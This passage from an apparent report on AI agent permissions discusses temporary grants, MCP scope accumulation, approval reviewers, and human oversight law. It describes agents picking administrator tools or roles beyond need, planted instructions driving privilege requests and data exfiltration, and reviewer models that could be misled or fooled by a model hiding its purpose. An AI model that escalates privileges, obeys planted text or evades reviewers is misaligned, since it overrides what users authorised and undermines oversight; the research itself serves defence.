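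The agent's own work can also make an approval outdated. All five models bundled two changes to the same ticket into one message, and the approver accepted both while the ticket was at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the approval for the second no longer matched the current version. LangChain applied the second change anyway. This makes batch approval awkward, because the approver reviews every action against the state that exists before the first one runs.

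A service can refuse an action at the last moment without ending the task. In a set of coding tasks, three of the models fixed a bug and tried to publish the fix when they no longer had approval for the production system. A service that ignored approvals published all 12 fixes, all of which passed their tests, while a service that checked approvals published none to production. In 11 of the 12 runs with the checking service, the agent instead published to a test system for which it had separate approval, and in the other it stopped. The instructions had named this fallback, which surely helped.

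The checked services had a perfect record partly because the scoring applied the same rule they did. The rule also has to list every fact that matters. If the rule doesn't state that the finance folder must be private, the check will pass even after someone makes the folder public. For a query that only reads data, the service must check before it returns the answer, because a later check can't undo the disclosure of the prices.

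### How temporary grants become standing permissions

The spending agent also runs Python scripts to draw its charts. After approving several of them, the analyst might write a rule that allows any command beginning with "python". The rule has no expiry date or limit on uses, and it doesn't restrict what the scripts do. Python is an interpreter, a program that executes whatever code it receives, so next month the same rule would let another agent run a script that deletes her files without prompting her for approval.

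Rules like this are common. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing shell commands by June 2026. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command outright and another 43% have rules for whole interpreters, which allow nearly as much. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these two percentages are of all active users or only of those with rules. If they are of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote an extremely broad one; if they are only of those with rules, about half did.

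The share with rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A rule stays in the settings file until someone deletes it, so the share can rise even if people write new rules at a steady rate. The growth therefore doesn't necessarily mean that users were becoming more careless, but it does mean that standing permissions build up. Each rule may have seemed reasonable for the task at hand, and finishing the task gives the user no particular reason to remove it.

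Software can also widen a grant beyond what the user approved. In one of the OpenClaw advisories, a user chose "Allow Always" for one exact command. OpenClaw saved the program but not its arguments, so the permission also covered running that program with different arguments.

Claude Code's auto mode partly addresses the problem by ignoring rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, which would otherwise let commands skip the reviewer, while still applying narrower ones. But it doesn't change the settings file, so the broad rules take effect again when the user switches to another mode. The analyst may have forgotten her Python rule by then.

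### Scopes that accumulate in MCP

The analyst's permissions for the billing service can build up in a similar way, even if she never writes a rule. When an agent needs a new scope under MCP's step-up procedure, its client requests a token that covers both the new scope and the earlier ones. Until the July 2026 revision, MCP did not make clear whether the server or the client should keep track of the earlier scopes.

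Soormally ran into the problem while testing WunderGraph's server with an example client from the official MCP software kit. The agent had permission to read employee data and then tried to change a record. The server responded that the change required the "employees:write" scope. The client requested a token with only that scope, and the new token replaced the old one, so the agent could no longer read the data. When the agent next needed to read, the client replaced the write scope with the read scope. The browser opened new authorization pages in an endless loop.

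The specification at the time recommended that servers list the relevant existing scopes along with the new one. This would keep clients simple, since they could copy each list without storing earlier scopes. Soormally objected that the recommendation conflicted with the underlying OAuth standard, in which the server names the scope necessary for the requested resource. A server would also have to inspect each client's current token to find out which scopes the client already had. He proposed that servers list what each operation needs and that clients add those scopes to the ones they already have.

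The July 2026 specification adopts that division. It calls accumulation "a client-side responsibility".

The Agentic AI Foundation says the change supports long-running agent workflows, which may need more privileges as new information appears. The change should prevent the endless loop, but no step in the procedure drops the billing scope once the agent has its prices. The client also builds the combined request from the scopes it asked for earlier, not the ones the user granted. Taken literally, the procedure means that if the analyst refused access to the contracts yesterday, the client could ask for it again today as part of a request for something else.

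The dispute was about which party should keep track of the scopes. For grants to be temporary, the client also has to drop some scopes, for example by requesting a token with fewer of them when a subtask ends.

### ConLeash: reusing an approval within a boundary

Most approval prompts let the user allow one call or allow the tool indefinitely. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) propose an intermediate option in *Options, Not Clicks*. Their system, ConLeash, sits between an agent and its MCP tools and reuses an earlier approval only for calls within the same boundary. It describes each call by where its input is located, where its output goes, how sensitive the data is and what the call does, such as reading, writing or deleting.

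ConLeash allows a new call automatically if it fits inside an approved boundary in every respect:

> the input location, **and** the output destination, **and** the data's sensitivity, **and** the effects all fall within what the user approved

In one example, an agent asks to search a file for prices. The user can allow searches in that file only or throughout the sales folder that contains it. If she chooses the folder, later searches there run without a prompt, but a search of her whole home directory triggers a new prompt. She can also set rules that no later approval can override, such as "never send files outside the project folder to external recipients". A language model translates each call into the four properties, and an ordinary logic program makes the decision.

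Li, Khabra and colleagues tested ConLeash with 16 people, who each did some tasks with ConLeash and others with a conventional prompt offering "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". Participants chose "Always Allow" within a boundary for 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% for "Always Allow" on the whole tool with the conventional prompt. ConLeash allowed 41.9% of calls without asking because they fell inside an existing boundary. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

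Participants were much more willing to give a lasting permission when they could limit it, and they avoided many prompts as a result. But they may not have chosen good limits. A participant who picks the widest option to avoid being interrupted again has allowed everything it covers, and 13 of the 16 said beforehand that they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. The sample was also small, and the participants were comparing a conventional prompt with one the researchers had invented.

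A larger test used 50 agent sessions from real work by six developers at two companies. Of the 1,435 tool calls in these sessions, 291 crossed a boundary that the user had previously approved. ConLeash caught 278 of these, and Claude Code's auto mode caught six. A permanent approval for a whole tool caught none, because the user is never asked again. In one session, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another. Auto mode allowed this as a local file operation, while ConLeash flagged it.

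The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers labelled the crossings using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary. They acknowledge that auto mode tries to judge whether an action is risky and doesn't track what the user previously approved. ConLeash is also slow for now, because the language model takes 4.69 seconds to describe each call. The decision itself takes about 8 milliseconds.

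ConLeash cannot set a time limit such as "allow for today". It narrows what a grant covers and which effects it permits, but its "Always Allow" options are standing permissions. If the analyst approves reading the billing folder for this report, an agent could still read new files there after the report is finished.

### Narrow grants or fewer requests

Suppose the spending report takes 40 billing queries. If each grant covers one exact query, the analyst has to answer 40 prompts. A single grant covering team totals until the report is done reduces that to one prompt, but she never reviews the other 39 queries.

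A grant can also be so narrow that it blocks harmless work. In some of Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests, each approval depended on the version of the entire ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read invalidated the approval. This caused three or four unnecessary refusals for each model. In other tests, he tied approvals only to the relevant facts, and all nine harmless cases went through.

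Tightening a grant doesn't always add prompts. Software can enforce an expiry, detect a revocation or compare a request with the approved one without asking anybody, and the analyst only has to decide again if a check fails. Most of the extra prompts come from limiting what a grant covers and how many times it can be used. It therefore makes sense to loosen those two limits where a mistake would do little harm, and to keep the automatic checks everywhere.

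The slides from UT Austin similarly divide actions by consequence. An agent can read files and make reversible local edits automatically, but a person must approve the exact action before it sends an email or publishes grades, and destructive actions may need approval from two people. One weakness is that the slides put reading in the mildest category, because the company can restore a badly edited chart but can't make a leaked discount secret again.

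For the spending report, the analyst could let the agent read each team's totals any number of times until the report is done, but require separate approval for any query that touches the contracts. She would then see one or two prompts instead of 40. This requires the billing service to distinguish totals from contracts and the agent's software to end the grant on time. If her only options are "once" and "always", she will probably end up choosing "always".

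## Asking for too much, and how far to trust the stated reason

Before the analyst sets limits on a grant, she has to judge whether the requested capability fits the task and how far to believe the reason the agent gave for requesting it.

### How often agents choose more power than they need

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested what agents do when they have both weaker and stronger tools for the same job. They built 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including databases, education and healthcare. Each has a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. The stronger tools exceed what the task needs in one of five ways: they use an administrator's authority, affect more people or systems, make lasting changes, skip safety checks, or expose more data.

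Any of the six tools can complete the task alone, so the agent never needs a stronger one. Two models checked this for every tool, and two human reviewers then checked each scenario. Yang and colleagues discarded the scenarios that failed and screened out descriptions that made the weaker tools look inadequate.

The first call to each weaker tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call succeeds. The stronger tools always work. The agent has five turns, and Yang and colleagues count a run as over-privileged tool selection under this condition:

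> the agent calls a stronger tool **while** at least one weaker tool is still untried

In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. Qwen3-4B, a small model, tried the normal advising system and got an error message with an instruction to retry. Without retrying, it switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules.

Six of the eleven models made over-privileged choices in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Most models were more likely to use an administrator's authority or skip a safety check than to affect more people or systems than necessary.

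#### What happens after a tool fails

GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool in 5 scenarios before trying any weaker one, in 13 after one weaker tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated failures erode an agent's confidence in the weaker tools. But their agents always met errors, so we can't tell from these counts how often the agents would have chosen a stronger tool without them.

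Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios on eight models and also tested three small ones with the errors removed. Qwen3-8B chose an over-privileged tool in 8.1% of scenarios without errors and 56.6% with them. The rate for Qwen3-30B-A3B rose from 6.1% to 63.4%, but errors made no difference to Llama-3.1-8B. This matters for capability requests because an agent often asks for more just after a call has failed.

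The rerun also suggests that the main measure is too lenient. An agent that tries each of the three weaker tools once and then switches to a stronger one does not count as over-privileged, even though any of the weaker tools would have worked on a second try. Kimi K2.5 made an over-privileged choice in 18.0% of scenarios by this measure, but it used a stronger tool at some point in 87.3%.

A low rate can also mean that the agent gave up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in the rerun, at 1.5%, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. That might be right for an agent that can ask a person for help, but these agents had nobody to ask. They also had all six tools from the start. An agent that prefers the stronger tool when it has both would presumably request it too, but neither study tested that.

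#### Whether instructions and training help

Yang and colleagues instructed agents to use the minimum necessary permissions and to retry at the same privilege level before going higher. On three small Qwen models, this reduced over-privileged choices, but the effect shrank as the weaker tools failed. In the rerun, the same kind of instruction reduced the rate for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B from 38.4% to 9.9%. For two of the eight models, however, the instruction didn't reduce the share of scenarios in which the agent ever used a stronger tool, and those models mostly used it later.

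General safety training doesn't reliably prevent over-privileged choices. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained to refuse harmful requests, its harm score on a separate benchmark fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

Training on the problem itself worked better. Yang and colleagues rewarded models most for finishing with weaker tools and penalized them for using a stronger one before trying all the weaker ones. This reduced Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little change in its scores on general tests.

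### The billing-role incident

The billing incident described earlier shows the same mismatch outside a simulation: the user wanted read-only access, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but Claude may have chosen that role because it was the least likely to run into another permission error.

The reviewer model could catch this without knowing Claude's reason because the user had said "read-only". If the user had written "sort out billing access", the role would have been just as excessive, but the reviewer would have had less to compare it with.

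### Computing permissions from the task

An organisation can also work out which permissions an agent needs when it assigns the task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that grants a permission only if it passes three checks:

> granted = allowed for the department **and** needed for the task **and** not part of a forbidden combination

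A fixed list sets what each department may use. A small language model reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs. Written rules then break up risky pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and sending requests to outside websites. Because the model makes its prediction before the agent starts, a web page that the agent reads later can't influence the prediction.

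Noyan used 600 synthetic tasks for a fictional company, 500 for training and 100 for testing. Each of the 15 permissions had a risk weight from 1 to 3. Compared with granting all 15, the department list alone reduced the total weight by 27.9%, and adding the model's predictions brought the reduction to 84.4%. The rules about combinations removed nothing further, because no forbidden pair got past the first two checks.

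The 84.4% figure includes permissions that the tasks needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The share of tasks that lost at least one required permission, 23%, is more informative. Noyan had decided beforehand that a deployable system should keep the model's share of such tasks below 10% and have a precision of at least 0.90, meaning roughly that nine in ten granted permissions are necessary. No configuration met both conditions.

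At the standard settings, Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, withheld a necessary permission in 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for the small model, but it granted nearly twice as much unnecessary access by weight.

Some of the error comes from how the company defines its permissions. A quarter of the small model's unnecessary grants were for reading the database, a single permission that covers both harmless and confidential records. Noyan argues that splitting such permissions would now help more than improving the model.

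Like ToolFence's initial list of steps, such a system might leave out the billing records, and the spending agent would then have to ask for them or fail. A request that the system didn't predict isn't necessarily overreach, since the system wrongly withheld something in almost a quarter of ordinary tasks.

Every task in the test was legitimate. Noyan expects the model to grant too much if an attacker manages to alter the task description.

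### Making the cost of privilege visible

In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose letting an agent expand its permissions during a task, with each addition deducted from a budget. The agent starts with a small set of permissions that don't count against the budget. It can add more until the budget runs out, within an outer limit set by its owner. The software also forbids certain combinations of permissions, regardless of how much budget is left.

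The agent pays for extra permissions by the minute:

> cost per minute = s × the sum of (h × w) over all extra permissions

Here, w is the power of a permission, which might be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises if the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination:

> s = 1 / (1 − the share of the combination already present)

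One risky combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change outside systems, which together would let an attacker plant an instruction and steal information. With one of the three, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The software refuses any request that would add the third. Each element stays on the session's record even after the permission expires, because the agent may still have the information in its context.

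Suppose a coding agent has read public comments, which count as untrusted input, and now has to repair a public project. Reading the code comes to 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. Write access would let the agent publish, which adds a second element. Reading and writing together therefore come to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute.

The agent sees these costs while it plans, including those for permissions it holds but isn't using. In a simulation by Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, an agent read the code first, requested write access after diagnosing the problem, and gave up both permissions when it finished. This cost 93 units, compared with 240 for requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start.

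In a simulated attack, a planted instruction led an agent to request access to one private project after another. It gained access to eight before a ceiling blocked the next. The owner then received one combined request for 22 private projects, from an agent whose task was to summarise public comments. That request should look much more suspicious than 22 separate prompts. The ceiling also prevented the agent from publishing what it had read.

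These simulations only illustrate the arithmetic, and Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa chose the numbers to make the behaviour visible. The budget and ceiling would restrict any agent whose credentials all pass through the software that enforces them. They could also block legitimate work. For example, an agent that has read both public comments and private code would need an exception to publish anything. The visible costs don't enforce anything, so they help only if the agent takes them into account.

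#### A test of visible costs

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested whether agents do. They labelled each tool in the 544 scenarios as "read", "write" or "administer" and gave it a cost from 1 to 10. There was no budget, so the agent could ignore the labels. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B.

| Added for the agent | Used a stronger tool before trying all weaker ones | Used a stronger tool at any point | Completed the task with weaker tools only |
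|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Cost labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Least-privilege instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved the share of premature choices but barely changed how often the agent eventually used a stronger tool. In one run with labels, the agent tried all three weaker tools, got three errors, and then used the stronger one. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried the first weaker tool and succeeded.

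The instruction may have an unusual advantage in this test, because it recommends retrying and a retry always works, while a real service might stay down. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also completed more tasks using only weaker tools with the instruction alone than with the combination.

The content of the labels mattered. When Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues instead listed each tool's response time in the same format, premature choices didn't fall significantly for any model and rose for some. The costs didn't have to be exact, at least for two small models, which kept most of the benefit when 30% of the costs were random.

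### Whether the approver should read the agent's account

An agent that needs more access can explain what it has tried and why that wasn't enough. Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how much of this explanation a reviewer model should see.

Anthropic's reviewer sees only what the user wrote and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's messages, its descriptions of the calls and their results. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer that the user "implicitly approved" something earlier. Removing the results also keeps out instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page.

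Anthropic compared this design with two alternatives. The reviewer did worse on a test set of cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions when it also saw the agent's messages and tool results. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less room to frame its actions. A reviewer that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

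This is some evidence for hiding the agent's account, but it isn't strong. Anthropic gives no figures for either alternative, and its set of real cases contained only 52 actions. It also added the messages and tool results at the same time, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them caused the problem.

The design makes it harder for the reviewer to tell where information came from. In Anthropic's example, an agent acts on "job abc123", which the user never mentioned, and the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that name in a query or made it up. The reviewer might also see the spending agent try to open a particular billing account without knowing that the account number came from a company document.

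Even when the agent's words are hidden, the reviewer can still misjudge what the user agreed to. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but misjudged what the user had authorized. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorize overwriting the project's history. Delegation creates another problem because the delegating agent's instruction appears where the user's message would be. Anthropic therefore also checks the task when it is delegated, while the reviewer can still compare it with what the user wrote.

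OpenAI's reviewer also receives the relevant tool outputs and the messages the agent shows the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It appears to receive the agent's justification too. Cunningham's change to the Codex code, *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, keeps the justification in the structured data about the action but stops Codex from repeating it as raw context for a retry.

With this information, the reviewer can see that the usage dashboard contained no prices, that the billing service rejected the first query, and where the agent found the account number. But an instruction planted in a tool output might now influence the reviewer as well as the agent. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers found cases where the reviewer could be misled into approving commands. They don't say whether the agent's messages or the tool outputs were responsible, and they report no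 comparison like Anthropic's.

Neither design can reliably catch a model that deliberately hides its purpose. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such a model could make a request that looks harmless. Both companies describe monitoring the agent's reasoning as a complement to reviewing its actions, since the reasoning might reveal a harmful aim that the actions don't.

Approvers could get many of the facts they need without relying on the agent's account. By August 2026, Anthropic's software showed its reviewer whether a code upload would go to a public or private destination. It also showed the current state of a project before a command that could discard unsaved changes to it. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa similarly propose that explanations given to an agent's owner should come from trusted records of the task and the requested permissions, because a planted instruction could control what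 the agent writes.

### What a checkable justification would contain

The spending agent justified its request by saying that the dashboard has no prices and the report needs each team's cost. The approver could check this reason and the details of the request against records the agent didn't write.

| Claim | What the approver could check |
|---|---|
| The report needs costs | The analyst's original instructions |
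| The agent's current tools can't provide them | A log of the calls it made, including errors and retries |
| The request is for the right permission | The scope that the billing service named when it rejected the query |
| This is the right account | The document or query where the agent found the account number |
| The agent will read only the totals | The exact query, or a limit that the software enforces |

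The agent's software should supply these records, because if the agent chose which errors to include, it could leave out a retry that worked. The records would be especially useful after a temporary failure. If they show a single "service unavailable" error followed by a request for an administrator's role, the approver can refuse and tell the agent to try again.

Showing the approver full tool outputs would bring back the risk of planted instructions. An error code and the name of the service that returned it would often be enough.

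Some claims are harder to verify. To confirm that no narrower role would work, the approver needs a list of the available roles and what each one allows. The analyst can probably judge better than a reviewer model whether the report needs a cost for each team.

A justification can also be true without supporting everything the agent asks for. In the billing incident, Claude could have truthfully explained that setting up billing access required a cloud role, which would justify some role but not one with full administrative control. It would help if the agent also had to name the next narrower option and explain why that wasn't enough. If the spending agent asked for the whole billing account, for example, it would have to explain why the team totals weren't enough.

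## What separates a substantive review from a nominal one

An approver can have all of these records on screen and still click "allow" without reading them. A review is substantive if its outcome depends on the request, so that the approver would probably refuse a bad request and approve a good one. In a nominal review, the approver would give the same answer whatever the agent asked for. An administrator who refuses everything stops every bad request, but his reviews are also nominal because his decisions don't depend on what the agent requested.

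A single decision can't show whether a review was substantive, because that depends on how the reviewer would have handled a different request. If the analyst approves a query for team totals after two seconds, she may have seen that it returned only totals, or she may not have looked. The log would be the same in both cases. Her review was substantive if she would have refused a query that also returned the negotiated discounts.

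### What the approver needs

The billing script could be written in two ways. One version saves each team's total in the finance folder, and the other also uploads the discounts to a charting website. To approve the first and refuse the second, the analyst must be able to see the difference, have time to notice it and understand it. She also needs the authority to refuse, and refusing must not count against her.

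If the prompt shows only the script's name and the agent's reason, even a careful reviewer can't tell the two versions apart. The prompt has to show what approving the request would lead to, such as which records the script reads and where it sends them.

The analyst may still not understand what she sees. If a prompt lists the scope "read billing", she may think it covers only totals unless she knows that it includes contracts. More explanation doesn't always help. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, cites an experiment in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The 220 clinicians in the experiment chose antidepressants for patients described in short texts, sometimes with a recommendation from a machine-learning system. They chose significantly less accurately when the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited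 but easily understood explanation. An agent's one-sentence justification might have a similar effect because it is also short and easy to understand, although the clinicians were choosing treatments rather than granting permissions.

The time an approver needs depends on the question. EDPS points out that people need less time to check whether a photo shows someone driving than to judge whether it shows a driving offence. The analyst can see in seconds that a script writes to the finance folder, but to find out whether the team totals would reveal a supplier's discount, she may have to call finance and wait for an answer.

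The analyst's refusal also has to change what the agent can do. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could formally override it, but EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. The analyst would be in a similar position if her manager had told everyone to let the agent finish its work. She would also lack real authority if the agent already held a credential that worked without her approval.

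Even if the analyst has that authority, she may have reasons not to use it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019), an automated system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices. Employees were supposed to validate the notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because their performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The analyst has a milder version of this problem, because refusing a request would delay her own report, while a leak might never be traced to her approval. Her company could make refusing easier by extending the deadline whenever a request is under dispute.

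These five conditions make a substantive review possible, but the analyst could have all of them and still approve out of habit or pay attention to the wrong thing. The EU's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from one that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. EDPS therefore includes "fitting intentions" among its conditions for effective oversight. For the analyst, this would mean caring about the supplier's contract as well as her own report.

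### How the law defines meaningful human involvement

A similar problem arose in European data protection law before AI agents were common. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company could try to avoid the restriction by having an employee click "confirm" on each decision.

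The EU's guidelines on Article 22 don't allow this. As quoted in the Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), they bar a company from escaping the rules by "fabricating human involvement" and require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Under the guidelines, a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies the system's output without any actual influence on the result, which is close to the definition of a nominal review above.

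According to the Dutch paper, what counts as "meaningful" isn't fully settled. The Dutch Data Protection Authority published its own guidance in July 2025, which requires assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

The UK has since written the phrase "meaningful human involvement" into its own version of the GDPR. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the phrase in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), updated in March 2026. The reviewer should have the training to understand the system, take the relevant data into account, and have the discretion and authority to change the outcome. The review must also happen before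 the decision takes effect. In one example, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and the ICO counts the human involvement as meaningful because an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

These criteria apply to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks aren't enough. Most capability requests, such as a request to read billing records, fall outside these rules because they don't involve deciding anything about a person. But a recruiting agent might ask for standing permission to reject job applicants. Approving that request once, however carefully, probably wouldn't satisfy the UK standard, because nobody would review the individual rejections.

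Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing an AI system the Act classes as high-risk be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026).

Awareness of automation bias addresses only part of the problem. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) recounts that the ICO identified two ways human review can fail. People may stop using their own judgement because they trust the system's mathematics, or they may struggle to understand its output and just agree. A warning might help with the first problem, but it wouldn't tell the analyst what "read billing" covers. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues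 that, by focusing on providers, the companies that supply AI systems, the Act doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

The table compares these texts with the conditions for a substantive review.

| Condition | EDPS | ICO draft criteria | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees what the decision leads to | Relevant information | Relevant data and factors | Monitoring of the system's operation |
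| Understands it | Expertise and training | Training and qualifications | Ability to interpret the output |
| Has time | Sufficient time for review | Not listed | Not listed |
| Has authority to refuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bears no penalty for refusing | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

An organisation could meet the criteria in the last two columns and still put its reviewers under great pressure to approve. Neither text sets a minimum share of bad decisions that reviewers must catch.

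### Why a high approval rate proves little

If an approver says yes to 97% of requests, it is tempting to conclude that she is rubber-stamping them. But the refusal rate depends on three things:

> R = bc + (1 − b)f

Let b be the share of requests that are bad. The catch rate, c, is the share of bad requests the approver refuses, and f is the share of good requests she refuses by mistake. The share of all requests she refuses is then R = cb + f(1 − b), where the first term is the share refused correctly and the second is the share refused by mistake.

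Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are bad. The three reviewers in this table each refuse 30 of them:

| Reviewer | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Bad requests approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 0 | 97% |
| Refuses 3% at random | About 1 | About 29 | About 29 | 97% |
| Refuses only harmless commands that look unfamiliar | 0 | 30 | 30 | 97% |

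The approval rate can't distinguish the perfect reviewer from the other two. It will also rise, even if the reviewer is just as careful as before, when the agent improves or the company adds a rule that blocks the worst requests before anyone sees them.

The refusal rate does reveal something if we have an estimate of how many requests are bad. Since mistaken refusals can't be negative, the correct refusals can't exceed the total:

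> bc ≤ R, so c ≤ R / b

If 10% of requests are bad and the approver refuses 3% of all requests, she catches at most 30% of the bad ones. In a batch of 1,000, 100 requests are bad and she refuses only 30, so at least 70 bad requests get through. She catches fewer if she also refuses some good requests. For example, if she refuses 1% of the 900 good requests, only 21 of her 30 refusals are correct, and she catches 21% of the bad ones.

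However, if only 2% of requests are bad, a reviewer who refuses 3% of requests could be catching all the bad ones. The bound is useful only when the share of bad requests exceeds the refusal rate.

The same reasoning applies to VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, and EDPS says this raises questions about whether they were exercising their own judgement. Because officers departed from the recommendations in only 5% of cases, they could have corrected at most a quarter of the system's mistakes if it misjudged 20% of cases, but all of them if it misjudged 2%. We can't tell from the 95% figure alone which error rate is closer to the truth.

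An organisation could have experts recheck a random sample of past requests to estimate what share were bad and what share of those the approver caught. But if 3% are bad, the experts would have to recheck about 1,000 requests to find 30 bad ones. They might also miss some for the same reasons the approver did, especially if they see only the prompt the approver saw.

### Planting requests that should be refused

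A more efficient method is to plant bad requests and count how many the approver refuses. Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable intervals, then immediately tells screeners whether they caught or missed them. The technique measures how well screeners do, though EDPS recommends it mainly to keep people attentive. The ICO's audit guidance in *Human review* similarly suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information to ensure that a reviewer's input is meaningful.

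In the spending example, the company could add a request to run the version of the billing script that uploads the discounts. The agent's software would have to block the script even if the analyst approved it. Since the company knows the request is bad, it can count her approval as a miss without working out what she was thinking.

The test also needs requests that should be approved, because otherwise an approver who refuses everything would get a perfect score. The ordinary queue has plenty of these, but someone has to check whether the refusals there were justified.

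#### How many to plant

If an approver catches all 30 planted requests, her true miss rate, m, could still be above zero. The chance of a perfect run is

> (1 − m)³⁰

A reviewer with a true miss rate of 10% has about a 4% chance of catching all 30 planted requests. So if she catches all 30, her true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 planted requests without a miss, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. If she misses three out of 30, her measured miss rate is 10%, but her true rate could be as high as about 24%.

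It takes far fewer planted requests to identify a reviewer who rubber-stamps. A reviewer who approves five out of five probably catches fewer than 45% of such requests, again at 95% confidence. A company can therefore find its worst reviewers quickly, but it needs a lot of data to show that a reviewer is very good.

These calculations assume that the planted requests resemble the bad requests the approver might face. Thirty variations on the same upload would test only whether she recognises that upload. She might still approve a request for an administrator role that looks like a routine fix.

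A company could collect 30 results faster by giving one planted request to each of 30 approvers. If 27 refuse theirs and three approve, the company can estimate the average miss rate at around 10%, but it can't tell whether those three approve everything or just happened to miss this one.

#### What planting costs

Planted requests take up the approver's time and can damage her trust in the company, particularly if nobody told her that tests would happen. Telling staff about the tests in advance, without revealing which requests are planted, seems fairer. Punishing people for misses would give them a reason to refuse anything unusual, which would improve their scores but block legitimate work.

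Announced tests can create a different problem, because the analyst may assume that a strange request for administrator access is another test and refuse it without reporting it. If the request was real, the company would lose its chance to find out that an attacker had planted instructions for the agent.

Planted requests are also hard to make realistic. An obviously malicious one will make the approver look better than she is, while a convincing one takes work to design and has to fit the task in progress. Frequent tests also change the approver's behavior, since someone who expects one request in 20 to be bad will probably read more carefully than someone who expects one in 1,000. But if the company plants only one per 100 real requests, it will need 3,000 real requests to plant 30.

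### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

A reviewer may fail a planted test because the approval prompt leaves out the evidence she needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". Planted instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

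This request looks acceptable because the user allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. The violation becomes visible only when someone connects the attachment with the raw rows and the user's original restriction. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself.

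A full log of the agent's steps would contain the evidence, but the approver would have to find the relevant entries and work out how they fit together. Hossain and colleagues designed an interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that does this for her. It shows:

- the user's original restriction, word for word
- the exact action, including the tool, the file and the recipient
- the combined consequence of this action and the earlier steps
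- links to the recorded events that support the consequence statement, with any gaps in the evidence marked

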